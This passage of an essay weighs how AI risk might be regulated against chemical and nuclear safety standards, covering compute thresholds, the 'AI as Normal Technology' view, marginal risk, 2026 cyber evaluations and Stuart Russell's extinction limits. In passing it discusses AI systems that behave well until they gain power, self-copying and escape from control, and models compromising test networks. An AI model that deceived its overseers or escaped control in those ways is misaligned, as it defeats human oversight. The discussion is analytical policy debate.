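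EPA's trigger quantities are lower than Europe's for some chemicals and higher for others. EPA's duties begin at 2,500 pounds of chlorine, about 1.1 tonnes, against 10 tonnes in Europe. For methyl isocyanate they begin at 10,000 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes, which is 30 times the European figure. Since a chemical is equally toxic in both places, the thresholds must also reflect judgements about how many sites to cover and how much burden to put on them.

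A list can also omit a dangerous substance. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The depot had filed a plan with EPA for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that year, which led EPA to strengthen the programme in 2017.

The rule has changed under each president since. The first Trump administration repealed much of the 2017 version in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded it in 2024, with most of the new duties due to begin in May 2027. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February, would change the requirement to consider safer technologies, among other things. The law firm Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* describes the proposal as a near-complete reversal.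 EPA expects it to save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year. The agency's public summary, *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), objects to burdens for which no specific data show a reduction in accidental releases.

The change was still a proposal on 24 September, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, counts more than 2,800 incidents at sites in the programme since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion of property damage.

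Those figures allow a rough comparison with the numerical limits. About 12,000 sites over 22 years make some 260,000 site-years. If every site had been exactly at the British limit, about 26 accidents would have killed 100 people or more, but none did. American sites have therefore done far better than the British limit without having to meet it, partly because many of them are water-treatment works or farm suppliers that could never kill 100 people. This record can't show whether they meet the Dutch limit. Even with no such accidents, the average rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90,000 per site-year, more than a hundred times the Dutch figure.

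Anyone who wants AI companies to meet "the chemical industry's risk tolerance" therefore has to choose which country's standard to use. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100 people would be within the British limit but a hundred times over the Dutch one, and the United States has no such limit.

### Tonnes and training compute

The European and American regimes both use trigger thresholds. A regulator can't study every site in depth, so it picks a quantity that anyone can measure in advance, sets a threshold, and reserves the heavy duties for sites above it. Several AI laws borrow this method, with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as the quantity. A common threshold is 10^26 operations.

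A legal threshold in tonnes works well for chlorine. The harm from a release depends partly on the wind and on who lives nearby, but the quantity on site limits it, because a site can't release more than it has. That limit doesn't change over time, since a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1974.

Compute has a looser connection with harm. More of it generally makes a model more capable, but so do better data and better algorithms, and the amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps changing. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator who relied only on a 10^26 threshold would have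 missed them. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

backslashN took the news as bad for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since a developer might build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to attract attention. A reply to the post added a fair qualification. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26, so the threshold may still catch the strongest ones.

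The obvious fix is a lower compute threshold, but it would only help for a while. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the company's change in position. According to him, Anthropic had called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported a Californian AI bill, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25 in about two years, and the lower threshold would have the same gap as the old one. European legislators also revised their threshold quantities for ammonium nitrate after an explosion in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, but they had no reason to expect a given quantity of the chemical to become more explosive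 over time.

Each time the threshold is lowered, it also covers more models that could do no unusual harm. That is tolerable if crossing the threshold only means sending in a report, but much harder to defend if it means waiting for a licence. Under the Seveso rules, for example, a site with 25 tonnes of chlorine has to write a safety report, but nobody takes that quantity to mean the site is too dangerous to run.

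Another possibility is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does because it also reflects better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, which are among the abilities that worry people most.

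The Seveso rules for unnamed substances combine the two kinds of measure. A laboratory test measures how toxic a substance is, and its toxicity determines how many tonnes trigger the duties. An AI regulator could similarly use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties follow. Testing is easier to rely on for chemicals, because a sample of chlorine behaves in the laboratory much as it does in a tank, whereas an AI model may behave differently in use. A compute threshold also counts compute that developers use badly as if they had used it well. McCandlish expected 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently, and called that outcome reasonable.

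## The argument that AI is a normal technology

A compute threshold puts duties on whoever trains a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the duties should fall instead on the companies that build products from models and the organisations that use them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, became the best-known case for treating AI like electricity or the internet.

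Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, and by "normal" they don't mean harmless or minor. They reject the view of AI as a separate, perhaps superintelligent species that people may be unable to control. They leave out military AI and describe what they see as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it.

### From slow adoption to resilience

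Their case for how society should handle AI's dangers runs roughly like this:

1. AI does harm mainly when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Organisations are slow to use AI where mistakes are dangerous, so people have time to notice failures and correct them.
3. A model often can't tell a harmful use from a harmless one, so the main defences against misuse have to lie elsewhere.
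4. Governments should therefore strengthen those defences instead of limiting who can obtain capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They separate the invention of a method from the building of products and from people's adoption of them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where errors matter. An earlier survey they worked on covered about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most of these programs used decades-old statistical methods.

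One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had been relying on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

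Narayanan and Kapoor use the same mechanism to answer the fear that an AI system will follow an order so literally that it causes a disaster. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run something important. This argument is weaker for a system that behaves well until it has power, because such a system would pass its early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem that developers already test for and AI can help detect, so their reassurance about such systems depends on how well those tests work.

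"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing as its main example of misuse. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password by email may ask a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and nothing in either request shows whether the message is for marketing or fraud. Training the model to refuse would block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, the paper would put the defences where a would-be attacker has to buy materials and order genetic sequences.

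In this argument, resilience means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They expect most of these to be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They distinguish a few, such as releasing models openly and spreading authority among several regulators, that would help with a normal technology but might make a superintelligent one harder to control.

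"AI as Normal Technology" objects to nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. The paper also argues that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Society would also be less prepared for a leak if it had relied on preventing one.

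### The rules they would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulation. They want developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, companies to report incidents, and each sector's regulator to set rules for AI in that sector. They point out that companies, including steamboat owners, have often competed by cutting safety, and that regulation stopped this by making the companies bear the cost.

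"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its modern example. Waymo, which it describes as the most cautious of four companies, did best. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. The paper describes the regulation as light, but regulators could take a company's cars off the road. Its main example of successful oversight therefore includes an element of ex ante permission, which applies to one use of AI and not to the underlying model.

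Narayanan and Kapoor also call nuclear power the right analogy for AI accidents. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but didn't race to run unsafe power stations, because the harm from an accident falls mostly on the country that cut corners. They expect the harm from careless AI adoption to fall mostly on the adopting country too. Chernobyl is a difficult case for this argument because its fallout crossed much of Europe. A flaw in a widely exported AI model would also reach users in many countries at once. Their analogy doesn't rely on nuclear licensing, but Congress required American companies to get a licence before running a reactor even though they already had strong reasons to avoid a meltdown.

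### Why they reject expected values

A natural way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a good way to find the probability of an AI disaster. That probability can decide the choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restriction would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. If that chance is 1 in 10, the restriction is worth $500 billion a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the restriction is worth $50 million a year, which is less than it costs.

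Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two ways to justify a probability. An insurer can infer the chance of a car crash from a reference class of millions of past drivers. A poker player can calculate the chance of being dealt five cards of one suit, about 1 in 500, from the make-up of the deck. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model, so the published estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the costs of restrictions are also uncertain, and that restrictions might even make a catastrophe more likely.

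They also object on political grounds. A liberal state, they argue, should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence requirement limits freedom in a way that funding for better defences doesn't, and they doubt that anyone can quantify the difference.

Reactors are a partial counterexample to the claim about probabilities. Rasmussen's team had hardly any meltdowns to count in 1975, so they estimated the probability of one from the failure rates of a plant's parts. That is a third way to ground a probability, and someone could try to do the same for an AI-assisted attack by estimating how many people would try, how many a model would help, and how many would get past each later obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this method relies on failure records, which exist for pumps but mostly not for terrorists. British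 and American nuclear regulators accept this point when they leave sabotage out of their numerical limits.

But regulators can impose controls in advance without knowing the probability of harm. The EPA makes chemical companies work out a worst-case release without estimating how likely it is, and early reactor licences rested on a similar exercise. So the argument is much stronger against numerical limits for AI than against a duty to demonstrate safeguards before release.

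Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish speculative risks from others. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurement settled which. An analyst might put the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, but further measurement is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a huge scale, as speculative, like the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. A 2026 reply on an online forum, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, classes it with nuclear war instead.

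The type of uncertainty matters less than it seems when a decision has to be made now. A space agency deciding today whether to build a deflector would give a 2% chance of impact the same weight whichever type of uncertainty lay behind it. The type does affect how much the agency can gain by waiting. With seven years before the possible impact, astronomers had time to keep looking. Nobody knows whether the decisive evidence about AI will arrive before the harm does, and this divides the two camps more than the type of uncertainty does.

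### Extraordinary interventions

In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, named after their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan described more exactly what they oppose. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity because of harms that are anticipated but not yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm (as when a company can't sell a tool because a criminal might misuse it), and bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

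Reactor licensing has only one of these features, which is that it anticipates harm. The company that must apply is the one whose plant might melt down, and Congress created the requirement through ordinary legislation. A law that required approval for AI models because bioterrorists might use them would have two of the features, since it would also restrict developers for what someone else might do. If the worry were that the model itself might malfunction or escape its developer's control, the developer would be responsible, and the same law would be no more extraordinary than a reactor licence. By this test, licensing is easier to justify as protection against accidents and loss of control than against misuse.

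Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force. It worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. Since rivals can match the best models within months, they argue, a government serious about nonproliferation would have to control openly released models, then paid online access to capable ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers.

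Advanced chips are AI's obvious counterpart to uranium, since few companies can make them. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure but doubt that they keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations gives their doubt some support, since a developer needs less hardware than many regulators assumed. Nonproliferation is also harder to sustain for AI because a single downloaded model can serve any number of people, whereas each bomb uses up its own uranium. But this also makes the first release of a dangerous model harder to undo, which is a reason to check it beforehand.

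The history of encryption offers some support for treating AI as a normal technology. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent is imperfect because the authorities feared that encryption would hide crimes, whereas some people fear that AI could help one person kill thousands.

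### Marginal risk as a standard

The normal-technology view doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but it does suggest a test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. If they are right, a regulator should ask how much a model adds to what people could already do, which is its marginal risk. In 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of openly released models. The analyst identifies a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds and how easily defenders could adapt.

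A marginal standard needn't be lax. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for reactors is a marginal standard, since it allows reactor accidents to add 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. It is strict because it sets a number and uses a baseline that reactors don't affect. AI developers usually set no number, and their baseline includes other AI models.

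Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can drift upward when each new model is compared only with those already available. Suppose that the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, that each new model raises that chance by a tenth compared with the models before it, and that regulators treat a tenth as negligible. After twenty releases the chance is about 1 in 150, nearly seven times the original, even though regulators have judged every increase negligible.

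Always measuring risk against a world without AI overstates how much refusing a single model would help. Suppose open models have already raised the chance of an attack from 1 to 3 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 3.1. Compared with a world without AI, the new model seems to add 2.1 in 1,000, but refusing it would prevent only 0.1 in 1,000 because attackers could keep using the open models. Existing models are therefore the right baseline for deciding about a single release, while a world without AI is the right baseline for deciding what to allow the industry as a whole. If every company uses only the first baseline, each can truthfully report a negligible effect for every release, even if the increases add up.

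Kapoor and Narayanan's own choice of baseline in May 2026 shows how much a language model's apparent contribution depends on the comparison. Security researchers have long had free tools that find software flaws automatically, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. These tools have been superhuman for years, and defenders ended up benefiting from them. A language model adds modestly to what an expert with such tools can do, but it may add a great deal for a teenager who could never have operated them.

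Risk also depends on how often people attempt harm, not only on what a model can do. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeed, there are 50 victims. If AI makes attempts so cheap that criminals make 10,000 a month and 2% succeed, there are 200 victims, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed. An assessment of only whether the model can do something new would miss this increase.

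### Using the past to predict the future

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity, computers and the internet to predict that AI will be adopted slowly, yet they deny that any class of past events can provide a basis for estimating AI risk. This looks like a double standard, and it raises the question of why AI would be enough like electricity to predict its adoption but not its risks.

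Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly but decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Their best defence is that past experience helps with the first prediction much more than the second. General-purpose technologies have spread through economies several times, and each time much of the delay came from people having to redesign workplaces and retrain, which depends more on organisations than on the technology. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. Similarly, a city that commissions a bridge in a new material can tell from earlier projects that the work will take years, but not how likely the bridge is to collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor also give no numerical forecast of adoption, and they say openly that they assume older patterns will hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

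That defence covers their claims about adoption, but they also make reassuring claims about harm. When they compare the bioterrorism risk from AI to that from the internet, or AI hacking to older tools for finding software flaws, they are choosing a reference class for risk. If there is no sound basis for estimating a risk at 10%, there is none for calling it "negligible" either. They might reply that they don't need a low estimate, because resilience helps whatever the risk is. This is true of most of their proposals, but not of open release, which they recommend pursuing cautiously while staying ready to change course. A government that changes its policy on open models can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

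Even their forecast of slow adoption depends on which earlier technologies AI is compared with. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades, are closer to AI than personal computers are. It also questions whether any earlier technology is comparable, since earlier machines assisted human thought and AI imitates it. And it notes that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and is little evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

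Slow adoption can also work against resilience. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The hospitals, schools and power companies that need to adopt the new defences will be slower. If they take a decade to use AI well, as the history of electricity would suggest, criminals have a ten-year head start. So although the prediction of slow adoption calms fears about sudden unemployment, it also makes the recommended defence look harder to build in time.

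The prediction also assumes that people remain the bottleneck. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said their core thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They added that many readers found the thesis almost tautological. By July 2026 Narayanan had added a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he told a machine learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He took the possibility seriously but said he wasn't losing sleep over it.

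The condition matters because some people in the industry expect the event soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance at 60% by 2028, the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor think has no foundation. To gather evidence, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation in November that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and much less on open-ended ones, and say that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in the first tests. They still expect AI to improve quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience at the centre of policy.

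### A normal economy with abnormal risks

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) wrote in May that the economic evidence fits a normal technology. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable.

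According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who replied to him, Thompson argues that all general-purpose technologies bring new risks, but that AI's are unusually hard to foresee because its abilities emerge in ways that even its developers don't expect. He could understand treating AI as normal and selling advanced chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The second plan, in his view, would need "extraordinary regulations".

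This split is consistent. Growth and employment depend on what millions of ordinary users do, while the risk of a catastrophe depends on the most dangerous use that anyone makes of a model, so the economy could change slowly even if the risk changed overnight. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the two questions are separate, and say that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They dispute that abnormal risk calls for extraordinary regulation, partly because Thompson doesn't define the measures he has in mind. He could answer that regulation of the electricity industry also varied with risk, since nuclear stations needed a licence while most of the industry didn't need a safety case.

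### The cyber evidence of autumn 2026

Attackers and defenders have both had capable AI for longer in computer security than in any other area, and the field produced a good deal of evidence in the second half of 2026. Some of it comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. Its earlier network, The Last Ones, required 32 steps to take over. AISI reported that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

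The institute then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks had a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that this one had no deliberate route in. The results, which Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes, were lopsided:

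| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the true success rate were 78%, twelve successes in twelve runs would happen only about one time in twenty, so the rate under these conditions is probably higher. The institute saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before on its networks. It said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that could, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

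The conditions favoured the models because AISI switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither solved any in the most difficult class.

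In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave attackers no new capabilities. The agents' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. The NCSC said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

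The report strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, but it also shows the problem with asking only whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Attacks rose markedly without any new weakness to exploit, and the NCSC saw "an uplift in capability" in tools that made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more exhaustive. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

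The NCSC's reassurance and AISI's alarm concern different models and targets. The attackers the NCSC observed mostly combined free hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and they succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic security. Zero Energy followed many of the practices the NCSC recommends, but the strongest models broke in every time. Good practice is stopping today's criminals, but the test gives reason to doubt that it would stop them if they had GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

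How long that difference lasts depends on open models. In 2025 they trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it cautions that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps. If they did, then even with a ten-month gap, anybody could download something like the November 2026 models by about September 2027. Safeguards and restricted access would then have given defenders ten months. Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to give them a few months at most. Even a few months would help a hospital a great deal, provided it spent them fixing its network.

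Defenders could use the same models. At a median cost of $168, a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its network and then repair whatever weaknesses it found. Kapoor and Narayanan want this kind of testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. But the company would need a version that will carry out attacks, and developers have good reason to keep those from the public. A government could resolve this by giving vetted defenders early access, which would combine resilience with some nonproliferation.

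Evidence from hacking is also a poor guide to the risk of epidemics, the harm that most worries people who compare AI with a hazardous installation. A company can repair software in days and restore its files from a backup, but deaths that occur before a vaccine is ready are irreversible. The biological defences that Kapoor and Narayanan propose, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are sensible whether or not AI adds to the danger. But Kapoor and Narayanan also call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and say it has long underinvested in preventing pandemics. Under the Seveso rules, the operator of a new upper-tier site has to describe its safeguards to the authorities before the site opens, and it can't count a sprinkler system that the council might fund later. A regulator who tolerates a model's risk because society can absorb the harm should likewise count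 only the defences that already exist.

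## The argument that AI should meet nuclear-grade limits

Kapoor and Narayanan want society to get better at absorbing harm, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, worries about human extinction, which nobody could absorb. He wants the developers of the most capable systems to show in advance that extinction is extremely unlikely, by a standard he takes from nuclear power.

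### Russell's calculation

In a December 2025 interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, Russell argued that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Whitworth's article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, also cites the probabilities that heads of AI companies have given for AI doing catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

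On these inputs, Russell understated the gap at least a hundredfold, since 10% is 10 million times 1 in 100 million, and 25% is 250 million times 1 in a billion. The comparison also mixes units, because his limit applies to each year, while the company leaders gave a total with no period attached. If the yearly risk is constant, a total risk P over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For 25% over ten years, that is 1 − 0.75^0.1, or about 2.8%.

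| Total risk | Spread over | Yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1.05 million |

The bottom row matches Russell's "100,000 to a million" almost exactly, whether or not he had a century in mind. Spreading the risk evenly across the years also makes AI look safer. If most of the danger falls in the year someone first builds a system that people can't control, the risk in that year is close to the full 25%.

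Another problem with the estimates is that "catastrophic harm" could include disasters that most people survive. Russell treats Amodei's 25% as a risk of extinction, but comparing it with an extinction limit is only fair if Amodei meant extinction.

Russell's inputs change from one appearance to the next. In The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview from the same month, he put the meltdown limit at 1 in a million, and 1 in 10 million for the best plants. He then compared AI with natural hazards, estimating that giant asteroids cause extinctions about once in 500 million years, and settled on 1 in 100 million as a round number between the asteroids and the best reactors. Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports that in Munich in January 2026 Russell set the same limit against a chief executive's 1 in 10 and got a factor of 10 million. The arithmetic is correct,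 but it divides a total probability by a yearly one. That month Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction was presumably "zero".

A limit of zero is unworkable, because a regulator who took it literally would have to forbid any activity that could conceivably lead to extinction, including some research meant to prevent it. The asteroid comparison is more useful, but humanity also lives with larger risks of its own making. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a thousand times Russell's limit. When Handelsblatt's interviewer brought up weapons, Russell answered that governments go to enormous lengths to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while the AI industry spreads its technology as fast and as widely as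 it can. Living with the risk of nuclear war is also a poor reason to accept a similar risk from AI.

### What regulators ask of reactors

The NRC benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times looser than Russell's figure of 1 in a million and a thousand times looser than his 1 in 10 million, neither of which is an American limit. Russell told the podcast that the industry started at about 1 in 10,000 and has since improved by a factor of 100 or 1,000. That may fairly describe designers' calculations for some new reactors, but the benchmark hasn't changed. In 1996 the NRC's advisory committee wanted to make 1 in 10,000 a fundamental safety goal. The NRC came closest to a limit of 1 in a million with a guideline on large releases, since abandoned, which the Commission had proposed only for further study, according to NRC staff (1998).

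Even with the corrected figure, AI would exceed the limit if the leaders' estimates are anywhere near right. Russell's extinction limit is 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown limit. Applying that ratio to a meltdown limit of 1 in 10,000 gives an extinction limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and a yearly risk of 2.8% is 2,800 to 28,000 times that limit.

The ratio is the weakest step in the argument. Russell gives no reason why extinction should be 10 or 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, even though the meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody outright and extinction would kill eight billion people. If the British limit for large accidents were extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow one such event in 800 billion years, which is stricter than Russell's limit.

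He could avoid the step by using individual risk. An event that kills everybody also kills each person, so the ordinary limits for one member of the public apply to it, however people feel about extinction itself. Britain's HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for people who live near an industrial plant. A yearly extinction risk of 2.8% is about 280 times that limit, and 28 times the limit for workers in the most dangerous trades. Even the lowest risk in the table, 10% over a century, is about ten times the public limit.

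A risk at the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1% over a century. Anyone who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction this century above 1% therefore believes that AI's average annual risk exceeds the limit Britain applies to a chemical works.

### Guesses and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether anybody has such an estimate, an objection they raise to all probabilities of AI disaster, and Russell largely agrees with them. He told the podcast that the 25% was "just a seat of the pants guess" and that the companies had no idea of the real figure. Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI, puts the risk somewhere between 5% and 50%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 published AI researchers, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reports that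 the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Surveying more people adds no data about extinctions. Engineers can examine a reactor's risk assessment and dispute how it treats each valve, but a chief executive's 25% has no comparable analysis behind it to dispute.

The claim that AI is "millions of times too dangerous" compares a limit with a guess, so it should carry little weight as a measurement. Russell's better argument is about the burden of proof. In 2023 he asked the US Senate to put the onus on developers "to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe", and he cited nuclear power, aviation and medicines as precedents (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). On the podcast he said a developer must prove that the risk of extinction or loss of control is below 1 in 100 million a year. This argument works even if the leaders' guesses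 are inaccurate. If the head of a drug company thought its new pill had a 25% chance of killing the patient, the regulator would refuse the pill until the company had shown that it was safe, without first studying whether 25% was right.

No developer could pass the test as Russell states it. It would take about 300 million accident-free years to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that a yearly risk was below 1 in 100 million. Nuclear engineers instead multiply the failure rates of parts, but the result is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about the safety of particle colliders. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000 a year, then the possibility of a mistake alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in a million. That is a hundred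 times Russell's limit, whatever the calculated risk.

Russell says he is "not banning anything". When companies reply that they don't know how to meet such a rule, he treats this as an admission against them, and he may well be right. But in practice the rule would stop the development of human-level AI until somebody invented a way to verify compliance. Russell seems content with that. He signed the October 2025 letter against building superintelligence before it is safe, and told Handelsblatt that human-level AI should wait until scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it.

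American reactor licensing doesn't use a test like this. It asks applicants to show that they can cope with specified accidents, but sets no probability that they must meet. Russell's more practical proposal is much like the American approach. He concedes that "safe" is too vague a requirement for AI, because a general system can do harm in too many ways to list. He wants red lines, a set of plainly unacceptable acts that developers must prove their systems won't commit. His 2023 list included copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. The list he gave Handelsblatt adds posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

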